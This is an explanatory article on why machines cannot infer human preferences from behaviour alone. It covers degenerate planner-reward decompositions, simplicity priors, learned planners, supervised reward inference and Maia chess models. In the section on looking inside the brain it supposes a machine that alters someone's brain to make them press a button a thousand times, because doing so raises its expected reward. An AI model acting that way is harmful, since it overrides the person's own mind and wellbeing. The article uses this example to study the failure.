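Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best. This excludes the examples of the hidden fines and the people who like slipping, in which different reward functions produce the same behaviour. Log-concavity excludes them too, because if two settings of the parameters gave every action the same probability, a setting halfway between them would have to make every action more likely, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions fit the data in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine the assumption of log-concavity.

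The two papers also measure errors differently. By squared distance, a reward of 0.01 for the café is very close to a reward of 0.01 for the doughnuts, although maximizing them leads to opposite dinners, while rewards of 1 and 100 for the café are far apart but lead to the same dinner. Skalse and Abate's scale avoids this problem because it tracks regret.

Hong and colleagues decided against measuring how well a machine would perform with the inferred reward function, because they could not put a limit on the loss without knowing where the machine will operate. Some environments magnify even a tiny disagreement between two reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about moving a reward function to a new environment.

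Some of the pessimistic results also depend on allowing every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate note that if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, and not on what happens next, nobody can be rewarded for slipping, and their argument about errors in the environment may no longer apply. In the lava grids, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the reward function could not include hidden penalties either. But such a restriction helps only if the person's true reward function satisfies it. That assumption is reasonable for landing a spacecraft on a pad, but much less reasonable for what people want from a city.

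For narrow tasks, a roughly correct planner may well be enough, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that the right bias with the wrong strength often still beat the Boltzmann default. It is harder to tell whether a planner is roughly correct, because the divergence in the second theorem compares the person's behaviour with what the planner would do given the person's true reward function, which is what the machine is trying to infer.

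Good predictions can't replace that comparison. If Alice goes to the café on 30% of evenings, the Boltzmann planner matches her behaviour perfectly with doughnuts valued 0.85 above the café. Only someone who already knows that she prefers the café can detect the divergence of 0.40.

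## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

If researchers can't write down the right planner, a machine might infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour. Evans and colleagues' program did this on a small scale, but it chose from a short list of planners that the researchers had written. A more general program could consider every possible planner and reward function, and keep the combinations that reproduce what Alice does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this wouldn't rule out any reward function, and they argue that preferring the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem.

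### Any reward function fits any behaviour

A *decomposition* of a policy is a planner and a reward function that together reproduce it. A planner p takes any reward function R and returns a policy, so the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy π if

p(R) = π.

As in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the machine already knows the person's whole policy, so it only has to choose among the decompositions.

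Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π, whatever R is. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. (The theorem's other half is that any planner that can produce π at all produces it for some reward function, which is true by definition.)

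Alice's behaviour in the evenings is therefore compatible with her loving the café, doughnuts, or standing in the rain. If she loves standing in the rain, her planner sends her out to dinner regardless of what she wants.

The same gap appears if the machine uses Bayes's rule. To work out how probable Alice's behaviour is under some reward function, it has to average over all the planners she might have:

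P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p).

Here P(p) is how plausible planner p is before the machine has seen any behaviour. The sum can't be calculated without P(p), and P(p) can't be worked out from any amount of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### Three degenerate decompositions

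Besides the planner that ignores its input, other strange planners also fit the behaviour. Suppose a person always picks A over B. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* decompositions that would explain this.

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Planner's choice | What a machine should do for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | A, since 1 is higher than 0 | Always pick A |
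| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | A, since −1 is lower than 0 | Always pick B |
| Indifferent: picks A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | A, as always | Anything |

The same constructions work for any policy, however complicated. The greedy planner's reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy planner's reward function is the negative of that one. The indifferent planner contains the person's entire policy, and its reward function is zero everywhere.

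A machine that accepts the greedy decomposition copies everything the person does, including eating doughnuts. If it accepts the anti-greedy one, it treats everything the person did as the worst option available, and does anything else. Nobody would believe either decomposition of a real person, but a machine can't reject them by checking predictions against behaviour, because both predict it perfectly.

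Armstrong and Mindermann also put a number on the possible harm, using a theorem from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which

regret ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The factor of a half arises because every reward function R has an opposite, −R. Suppose R is a reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, and call that gap M. If the machine's policy falls short of the best by x under R, it falls short by M − x under −R, where the best and worst policies swap places. These two shortfalls add up to M, so at least one is half of M or more.

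If a machine makes a single choice between A and B, with rewards between −1 and 1, its largest possible regret is 2. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less. This is a worst case, and a machine that acts on a sensible guess will often do much better. But without assumptions about how a person plans, a machine that knows everything they would ever do has no better guarantee than one that has never observed them.

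### Why watching people in more places does not help

Inverse reinforcement learning already had problems with ambiguity, but more observation can reduce them. Suppose Alice plans perfectly and always walks down the same street to the café. She may like the café, or she may like the street. A machine can find out by watching what she does when the council closes the street or the café moves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh in which observing optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments resolves this kind of ambiguity. (Some ambiguity remains, such as whether every reward is twice as large, but it makes no difference to what Alice prefers.)

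The method works because Alice's planner is already known to be perfect. If her planner could be anything, closing the street shows only what she does when the street is closed, which the machine's lookup table already included.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. A player has a very strong hand, which her opponent, Bob, can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting as if he has those cards, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

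Armstrong argues in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that watching her elsewhere helps us tell which only because we already assume a great deal about how people work. We might see her respond to Bob's flirting, confide in a friend, or act on a glimpse of Bob's cards, but we need those assumptions to interpret these clues. Someone could in principle want Bob and still behave, in every situation, exactly like a person who only wants money. We would hardly recognise such a person as human, but the behaviour alone doesn't rule them out.

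### Why simplicity does not settle it

Machine learning has many results like Theorem 1, called *no free lunch* theorems, and they rarely cause much trouble. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, but a program that favours simple curves often predicts the next measurement well. This is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A machine could apply it to decompositions too.

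Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have high complexity because no program can do much better than list them. The usual way to turn complexity into probability is to halve an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

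By this measure, the degenerate decompositions are close to the simplest possible. We can make the shortest program for the simplest decomposition output the person's policy by adding one instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate decompositions. For the indifferent one, they only need to output "follow this policy whatever the rewards" and a reward of zero. If all these additions take 200 bits, each degenerate decomposition is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest one, which is a small difference when a description of what a person would do in every situation might take billions of bits.

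Turning a decomposition into its opposite is simpler still. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that multiplies every reward by −1 and then does what p would do. If −p receives the reward function −R, the two minus signs cancel, so −p produces the same policy as p does with R.

Suppose Alice values the café at 2 and doughnuts at 1, and discounts hyperbolically. In the reversed account, she values the café at −2 and doughnuts at −1, and her planner treats every penalty as a reward. Both accounts predict the same walks every evening. A machine that accepted the reversed account would try to keep her out of both places, and if it had to choose one, it would send her for doughnuts.

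The minus signs add a few bits to the program at most. They may even shorten it, because reversing a decomposition twice gives back the original, so if one reversal makes the program longer, the other makes it shorter.

Physicists also have theories that no observation can tell apart, but they can usually ignore the problem. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer would build the same satellite with either theory. But a machine would treat Alice differently, in ways she would notice, depending on which account of her preferences it used.

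### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the wrong decompositions are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but it does not show that a preference for simplicity would select one of them. If each extra bit of length halves a decomposition's starting probability, one 200 bits longer than the simplest is about 10⁶⁰ times less likely. If the right decomposition happened to be the simplest, a machine that followed Occam's razor would almost certainly choose it.

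So the argument also depends on the right decomposition being substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition "right" if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They offer the claim about complexity as a conjecture and argue for it informally. A proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable decomposition, and anyone who had that definition could tell the machine to look for a decomposition that fits it.

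They argue, in part, that an account of someone's biases is very detailed. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner has to specify how large this effect is, why it seems larger for chocolate than for wine, and how it differs from person to person. Given the right decomposition, a machine could calculate how much someone loses through their mistakes in any situation. The degenerate decompositions contain no such detail. Under the greedy and indifferent ones, the person never loses anything, and under the anti-greedy one, they lose the same amount at every step.

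Armstrong later argued more simply, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, uses the example of someone bidding for chocolate. In a simplified version, a person bids £5 for a bar. They may value it at £5, or they may value it at £3 and bid £2 too much because they have just seen a high number. The machine has to infer two numbers, the value and the bias, from a single bid, so it needs more information.

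Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what is rational. A psychologist found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within a single culture have disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A division of behaviour into goals and biases that matches someone's judgements therefore contains information about the judge as well as the person judged. This also makes it hard to separate goals from biases by asking people to assess their own rationality.

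Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer people's goals from their behaviour, and nobody has found one that works.

These reasons suggest that the right decomposition is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and even a very complex decomposition could be the shortest way to generate it. Suppose a person makes thousands of bids, each equal to the item's value to them plus a tenth of the last number they saw. A program that stores the values and adds the tenth would be much shorter than a list of the bids. The rule for the bias contains information that no single bid does, but it makes the program shorter. If people's minds work like this throughout, the degenerate decompositions would contain the same short program plus a few extra lines.

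Even then, we couldn't tell from the program which part of the sum was the mistake. A machine could take the stored values as the reward function and treat the added tenth as anchoring. It could also take the whole sum as what the person wants at that moment and conclude that they plan perfectly. The second reading needs a simpler planner. And if Christiano is right that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes, the shortest program for a real person's behaviour may contain nothing that looks like a list of values.

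The conjecture therefore seems likely to be true, but much of the argument depends on it. One 2018 peer reviewer of the submitted draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* also expected the central claim to hold, but said that it needed more rigorous support and that the number of extra bits could be large unless someone put a limit on it. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors explained why they thought the right decomposition was complex. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about people but included no experiments with them.

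### Other ways to measure simplicity

Program length isn't the only way to measure simplicity, and a different measure might penalise the degenerate decompositions. The greedy one, for example, is slow. To find the best of five actions, the planner evaluates the reward function five times, and each evaluation runs the whole policy to compute what the person would have done.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider complexity measures that count running time as well as length. These measures don't penalise the indifferent decomposition for extra running time, because it runs the policy only once. They need not penalise the greedy one either if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's code, because it can then detect that the code is just the policy in a wrapper and run the policy once.

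Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't help, because the indifferent decomposition has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy one has a very simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would rule out all three decompositions. But a machine could still use the indifferent decomposition in some situations and the greedy one in the rest, and adjust the mixture until the two parts matched in complexity.

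Practical machine learning programs use *regularisation*, a penalty on complicated models that is much cruder than Kolmogorov complexity. When Shah republished an early version of Armstrong's argument, he noted that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularisation, though he thought it suggested that regularisation would fail too.

Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the right decomposition of Alice's behaviour and every other decomposition takes a million characters. Occam's razor would then pick out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the steps of their proof take only a few bits. This requirement is easy to accept for steps like adding a minus sign or finding the largest of several numbers, which are short in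 most ordinary languages. But they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

This is a gap in the formal result, but engineers can't easily exploit it, because they would have to know the right decomposition already to design the language. A less direct version would give short names to human concepts such as temptation and regret. It would favour more sensible decompositions, but only because its designers had built their own understanding of people into it.

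### Looking inside the brain

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and a brain scan might show the difference. Theorem 1 concerns only the policy, so it doesn't cover a machine that can also observe how the brain produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this possibility and illustrate it with two short programs for the poker player, both of which call Bob's bet. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the code can see that the first program is designed to win money and the second to lose to Bob.

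But that works only if names in the code, such as "chance of winning", mean what they appear to mean, and neurons don't come with names. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes between knowing how a system is wired and knowing which parts of it are beliefs and which are preferences. He grants that simplicity is a good guide to the wiring, but thinks that using it to choose the labels leads back to the degenerate decompositions. In the simplest labelling, a version of the indifferent planner, almost the whole brain is an "action selector", and beliefs and preferences are just wires that pass signals through. This labelling is simplest because it doesn't have to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

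In the early post that Shah republished, Armstrong describes a machine simple enough for anyone to know all of its workings. It presses a left-hand button over and over. If an outsider flips a switch, it presses the right-hand button instead, and if they flip the switch again, it goes back to the left. There are three natural accounts of what it wants:

- It wants to press the left button, and the switch overrides this, like coercive brain surgery.
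- It wants to press the right button, and the switch frees it from some constraint.
- It always does what it wants, and the switch changes what that is.

The full description of the machine fits all three equally well. Drugs, propaganda or a good advertisement can also switch people's behaviour, and a machine that misreads the result could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small chance of misreading it may be enough. Suppose a machine can leave someone alone, so that they get a total reward of 5 over their life, or alter their brain so that they press a button a thousand times. It assigns a 99% probability to the presses being worthless to them and a 1% probability to each press being worth 1. The expected reward from altering them is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so a machine that simply maximises expected reward will alter their brain.

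A commenter on *Learning human preferences* argued that splitting an agent into goals and other parts can make it simpler to describe. For example, hockey teams switch ends after the first period. An observer who knows that each team wants the puck in the other's net only has to note the switch, while one who has just recorded where the players skate has to start again. People find the idea of a preference useful for making predictions, and the commenter thought an AI would too. Armstrong replied that this division feels simple to people because they already understand minds, and that it may not be simple for a machine that doesn't. But he agreed that it might be, and that researchers should test it.

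de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is hopeful about a neighbouring problem. People care about far more than they ever show through their actions, and he argues that a machine could infer the rest because values have a rational structure, which lets it infer some of them from others. He would use Bayesian models of how people think. Such models usually start from an assumption that people act fairly sensibly on what they want and believe, so they don't get round Theorem 1, though they may make good use of the assumption.

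### How people read one another

People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. The theorem implies that they could not do this from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, and conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that did not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they specify which reward functions are more likely and roughly what counts as rational behaviour.

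Most of these assumptions are so familiar that they are hard to notice. For example, we assume that someone who is red in the face and shouting is angry, and that alcohol impairs people's judgement. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, another post in Shah's series, suggests a few assumptions that researchers could give to a machine, such as that regret is bad and that what people say should mostly agree with what they do. Evans and colleagues made a normative assumption when they chose to report the value of Alice's meals before discounting.

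A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows how much can depend on which behaviour a machine treats as a lapse. Someone drinks a lot of coffee and has never tried heroin. A machine might infer that they would rather not depend on coffee, and that drinking it is a lapse. Or it might infer that they would love heroin, since people who take it tend to want more, and that not trying it is the lapse. Both accounts can match the person's behaviour exactly. We dismiss the second because we think a craving created by a drug is poor evidence of what someone wants, but a machine has no basis for that assumption unless someone supplies it.

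Armstrong expects the shared assumptions to make the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers wouldn't have to work out the right assumptions from first principles, because they could extract the ones that people already use. In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a critic objected that the rules people use to interpret one another are also part of a fallible mind, so the same theorem would apply to a machine that tried to infer them from behaviour.

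Armstrong conceded that extracting the rules is no easier than extracting preferences, but he didn't think either was hopeless. He proposed to define preferences by what goes on inside people's heads. People imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others, and he would use those labels as the starting point for working out what they want. Because this definition refers to more than behaviour, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

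The critic replied that neuroscientists can't read such labels today, and expected most of them to doubt that it would be possible within ten years. Even if they could, someone would have to decide which labels count, because your brain also contains judgements that aren't yours, such as when you imagine how your sister feels about her job. The critic added that a machine that used your beliefs about the world might also repeat your mistakes about engineering. Even so, the critic was more optimistic about this approach to learning values than about any other.

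This exchange seems to get the theorem about right. Looking inside the brain gives a machine more evidence, but the claim that a certain pattern of activity is a preference is still a normative assumption. Agreement among people gives researchers somewhere to start, but it doesn't prove the shared assumptions correct, since a whole culture can be mistaken about what is good for people.

Nobody knows how many assumptions a machine would need. Ruling out the three degenerate decompositions by name would take very little information, but it would leave mixtures of them and the reversed version of every sensible account. A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* thought that even an alien could form roughly our concept of human motivation, at least for clear cases, from about ten labelled examples and plenty of unlabelled video. In the post on the information argument, Armstrong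 suggested that a machine that already understood human concepts might only need to be told to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. When someone asked whether he would trust it to extract the right assumptions that way, he said no, though he expected it to come much closer than other approaches.

*Learning human preferences* describes a hopeful case, in which a few assumptions are enough for a machine to work out the rest, and a bleak one, in which preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even a large number of labelled examples can't separate them. The theorem is compatible with both. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers need to run experiments where they supply some of the missing information, for instance by watching people pursue known goals.

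## Learning people's biases from tasks whose goals are known

A chess player who leaves her queen where her opponent can take it has almost certainly made a mistake. We can tell because we know she wants to win. If researchers watched people do enough tasks whose goals are known, they might learn what kinds of mistakes people make, and use this to interpret behaviour when they don't know the goal.

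Reddy and colleagues did this for one kind of mistake when they inferred how the Lunar Lander players thought the game's physics worked. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to do it for any kind of mistake, using a neural network instead of a hand-written planner.

### Two ways round the impossibility theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem relies on allowing any planner. Shah and colleagues start by assuming that a person plans the same way in similar enough environments. This isn't enough, because in the reversed account of Alice, where she hates the café and always pursues what she hates, she also plans the same way every evening. So they add a second assumption, which comes in two versions.

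One possible assumption is that researchers know the person's goal in some tasks. Suppose an experimenter pays Alice £50 to reach the library on Monday and £50 to reach the station on Tuesday. She heads for the right place each day, though she may get lost or distracted on the way. If Alice planned to get what she dislikes, she would have avoided the money, and if her plans ignored what she wants, she would have taken the same walk both days. The machine can therefore rule out both models of her planning before it tries to infer preferences it doesn't know, such as what she likes for dinner.

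All of Alice's behavior would still fit a planner that works normally when someone is paying her and backwards at dinner. The assumption that she always plans the same way is supposed to rule this out, but Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he couldn't state it formally, because a planner with a list of exceptions is technically still a single planner. In practice, the researchers use one neural network for all the tasks and rely on such networks' tendency to learn simple rules.

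The other version assumes that the person is close to optimal. This rules out the reversed account, because someone who always does the worst thing for their goals is as far from optimal as possible. It doesn't require knowing anyone's goals, but it assumes that nobody's biases are very severe.

### Training a network to plan

A program can find the best policy by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, so that value spreads outwards from each reward to the squares around it. A *value iteration network* is a neural network that imitates this procedure but replaces some of the fixed rules with adjustable numbers. Training can adjust those numbers until the network plans like a particular person, biases included. Training can also infer a reward function from the person's behaviour, by holding the network fixed and adjusting the reward function until the network produces that behaviour.

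When some goals are known, the method has two steps:

1. Train the network on the tasks with known rewards until it reproduces what the person did.
2. Freeze the network. For each remaining task, adjust a reward function until the network produces the observed behaviour.

Without known goals, the method starts from a perfect planner instead:

1. Simulate a perfect planner on random tasks and train the network to imitate it.
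2. Use this network to make a first guess at the person's reward functions.
3. Adjust the network and the reward functions together until they reproduce the person's behaviour.

The joint adjustment begins near perfect planning, so it will probably reach a slightly flawed planner before a backwards one. This imposes an assumption only loosely, since the result depends on how long training runs. When Filan suggested penalising departures from the perfect planner instead, Shah agreed that this seemed better.

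### How well the learned planners did

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people so that they could check the answers. The simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and their steps sometimes slipped sideways. There were six types. One planned perfectly. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naive like Alice and one sophisticated like Beth. One was short-sighted, one was overconfident that its steps would go as intended, and one was underconfident. The researchers also made a version of each that chose with Boltzmann noise, for twelve types in all.

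Each run used 8,000 demonstrations from one type of person, and each demonstration was a complete policy for one grid. The method with known goals received the true rewards for 7,000 grids and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by finding the optimal plan for it and dividing the true reward that plan earned by the most any plan could earn. They averaged the scores over ten runs with different random seeds.

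For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate a perfect planner or a Boltzmann planner, and used it without learning anything about the person. The table also includes an exact planner, which assumes that people plan almost perfectly and calculates values directly instead of approximating them with a network.

| Planner | Six types without noise | Six types with noise | All twelve |
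|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| The same, without starting from a perfect planner | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Exact, assumed optimal | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But for simulated people whose choices had no noise, learning from known rewards did no better than assuming they were perfect, even though five of the six types were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, even if they take an odd route. Shah told Filan that the score depended mainly on finding that square. The test was therefore probably not very sensitive to the biases, and it would have been harder if more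 of the simulated people had ended up in the wrong place, as Alice does.

The gains were largest for people who both discounted hyperbolically and chose noisily. For them, the network that learned from known rewards scored about 99%, compared with about 76% for the Boltzmann assumption. The method without known rewards also scored only about 76% on these people, but it did slightly better than the network with known rewards on everyone else, so the whole advantage of knowing some rewards comes from this one group. Shah had expected known rewards to help much more.

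When the method without known rewards did not start from the perfect planner, it scored almost nothing but made the best predictions. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and had each method predict what the person would do. The version without that starting point was right about 69% of the time, compared with 60% for the network that learned from known rewards, and it was the most accurate for all twelve types of people. It also learned the least about what people wanted, which fits Christiano's argument that predictive accuracy doesn't show which behaviour is a mistake.

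### What the network costs

With people who planned perfectly, the exact planner scored 98.1%. The network scored 86.9% when it learned from known rewards and 88.5% when it learned without them. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for the second method, but its full results list that figure under a variant that adjusts the network and the rewards in turn instead of together.) The network's imperfect planning alone put it more than nine percentage points below the exact planner in both cases.

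Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their results support this for people without noise. On them, the exact planner averaged 96% and beat the network that had learned from the right data, although the planner's assumptions were slightly wrong for five of the six types. With noise, the exact planner did much worse, scoring only 9% on people whose sole flaw was Boltzmann noise. An exact Boltzmann planner would have been harder to beat, since it could allow for noise without the network's errors, but the comparison didn't include one.

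The researchers hoped that better networks would make their approach practical, and suggested that until then machines would need some mixture of data and known biases.

### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

A machine with enough examples of behaviour whose goals are known may not need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025, revised 2026), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues train a network to predict the reward function directly from behaviour, much as an image classifier predicts which animal is in a photograph.

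For each of many tasks, the training data include some recordings of behaviour and a set of situations labelled with their true rewards. One part of a neural network condenses the recordings into a list of numbers that describes the task. Another part uses this list to predict how rewarding a given situation is. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions. Nobody has to specify what kinds of mistakes people make, and the labelled situations can include ones that nobody visited.

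Schwarzer and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' test with 30 runs instead of ten. For all twelve types of people, their method came close to the maximum score and matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards. They think this is because their network doesn't have to learn to plan and then work backwards from a plan.

They also prove that the method is *asymptotically Bayes-optimal*: as the number of training tasks grows without limit, the machine's decisions approach the best that could be made, on average, from the same evidence. Suppose that among people in the training data who behave exactly like Alice, 60% prefer the café by 1 and 40% prefer the doughnuts by 1. Given enough data, the network will predict that the café is better by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the machine will choose the café. This will be wrong for the 40% who prefer the doughnuts, but the machine can't identify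 them because they behave exactly like the others. If behaviour were unrelated to goals, the machine would use the average goal in its training data.

The theorem requires that the network can represent the right answer and that training finds the best fit, which nobody can guarantee for a real network. It also requires labelled situations from everywhere the machine might go, and new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

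### Robots that learn from bad demonstrations

For a harder test, Schwarzer and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In one task the arm had to reach a point, and in another it had to pick up an object and carry it to a point. They measured the remaining distance to the goal as a fraction of the starting distance, and scored performance as 1 minus the average of this fraction over time. A negative score means the arm or object was on average further from the goal than when it started.

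Some of the demonstrations were deliberately bad. In one set, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal on the far side of the workspace. The rewards the machine learned from this set let it score 0.93 on reaching, close to the 0.96 it scored when trained on the true rewards. The methods that imitate demonstrations, or assume that they are good, all scored below zero. In another set, the arm only gestured towards the place where the object should go. The machine scored 0.82 on picking up and carrying the object, compared with 0.90 with the true rewards, although no demonstration had shown an object being moved.

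The method handled large, consistent errors better than random ones. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its target, a machine that has learned this rule can work out exactly where the target is. Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones when the machine has no tasks with known goals to learn from, but enough such tasks can make them easier to correct.

These results used 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 labelled situations. On the carrying task, with the arm circling the mirror image of the goal, the machine scored 0.78 with all the data, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labels each. Some failures occurred because the trained robot entered situations that the labels didn't cover and found rewards there that weren't real. A machine meant to surpass people is likely to meet this problem often, because it will enter situations that people haven't been in, and someone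 must be able to judge how good those situations are.

Schwarzer and colleagues also trained a network to predict the best action instead of the reward. This network needed much less data and scored 0.70 on the carrying task with the smallest dataset. But a person has to label the best actions in advance, so the machine can't become better than that person. If people label rewards instead, the machine could find better actions itself.

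### Chess and the mistakes of real players

Programs produced all the behaviour in these tests, and the researchers knew the rewards because they had set them. Chess is one of the best sources of similar data from people, because nearly everyone who plays wants to win, chess sites store millions of games with the players' ratings, and a strong program can evaluate each move.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of chess-playing neural networks based on the design of AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network is trained to predict the best move, while Maia's networks are trained to predict the move a person made next, each using games by players at a different rating. Strong chess programs usually search through possible continuations, but Maia does not, because searching made its predictions worse.

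They tested the networks on players at nine rating levels, from 1100 to 1900. Each level had about 500,000 positions, according to Maia Chess' *maia v1*, the project's page about the first version. Accuracy ranged from 46% to just over 52%, and was lowest when the network for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. That lowest figure equalled the best result at any level from Stockfish or Leela, another strong program. Each network was most accurate for players near its own rating, which suggests that it had learned how people of that strength play, including their mistakes.

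Its successor, *Maia-2* (2024), uses one network for all skill levels and takes both players' ratings as inputs. It predicted moves better than the first Maia across most of the range of move quality. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how a researcher can keep the network and the position fixed and change only the rating, in eleven steps from below 1100 to at least 2000, to predict what players at each level would do in that position.

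*Chessformer* (2026) introduced the current version, Maia-3, whose largest model predicts 57.1% of moves correctly. A version with about a sixteenth as many parameters gets 55.4%. Allie, the previous best model, gets 55.9% but is 70 times the size of that smaller version. Predicting moves is hard because a chess player usually has more than 30 legal moves, and players with the same rating often choose different ones.

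Weaker players' moves are harder to predict. *Matilda* (2026) reports that in rapid games, Maia-3's largest model correctly predicted 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2% by those rated 2500 to 2800. Maia-2 predicted 48.7% and 52.0% for the same groups. So the models are least accurate for some of the people whose mistakes a machine would most need to model.

Together, Maia and Stockfish can produce a model of human errors. Suppose Maia predicts that 45% of players rated 1100 would grab a certain pawn, and Stockfish calculates that doing so loses a rook. Combining the two programs identifies a specific mistake and shows how common it is, how much it loses, and at what rating players stop making it. This doesn't require a psychologist to name the bias first. Anyone can use Maia-3 this way by setting a rating, such as 1500, and requesting a move.

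Even a perfect Maia would be only part of what a machine needs to infer goals. A planner takes a reward function as an input, but Maia doesn't, because everyone in its training data is assumed to have the same goal. It can't predict what a 1500-rated player would do if she wanted a quick draw, or wanted her nephew to win, so nobody can use it to infer her goal from her moves. That would require games by people with many different goals, and a record of each player's goal in each game.

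We are also assuming that players want to win, though this is a safe assumption for most games. Some players make dubious sacrifices because they enjoy wild positions and would rather lose an exciting game than win a dull one. An error model based on Stockfish would count these sacrifices as blunders.

### Whether biases carry over to new tasks

Shah and colleagues, Schwarzer and colleagues, and Maia's developers all tested their models on much the same kind of task they trained them on. The theorem for the direct method requires this similarity. Suppose we move the machine from the earlier example to a city where only 30% of the people who behave like Alice prefer the café. It will still choose the café, because 60% of such people preferred it in the training data, and it will be wrong about 70% of them. The behaviour it observes looks the same as before, so it can't detect the change.

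Shah and colleagues call their assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks "very strong". They think it is reasonable for variations on one task, but say people probably have different biases in different tasks because they use different rules of thumb. Biases may also change with practice, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning how people fall short assumed that people's policies stay fixed.

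The tasks with known goals also differ consistently from the rest of life, because they are mostly games and experiments in which someone else sets the goal and losing matters little. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because a second £50 may be worth less to someone than the first. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to a person who follows the standard theory of rational choice. But he noted that an experimenter can hand out only so many tickets, and no experiment could offer stakes like those of choosing a career or approving a motorway. High stakes might make people more careful or make them panic. Even Maia's first tests left out moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock, in case they were moving at random, so those tests provide little evidence about people under severe pressure.

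Researchers can learn how people miscalculate by assigning them a single goal, but many of the mistakes in question arise when people weigh one thing they want against another. Chess involves no choice like the one between the doughnut shop and the café. To learn about temptation from known goals, researchers would need to know already how much a person valued each option. They could offer one lottery ticket today or two next week and count impatience as a mistake, but they would again be relying on a normative assumption, which the person might disagree with.

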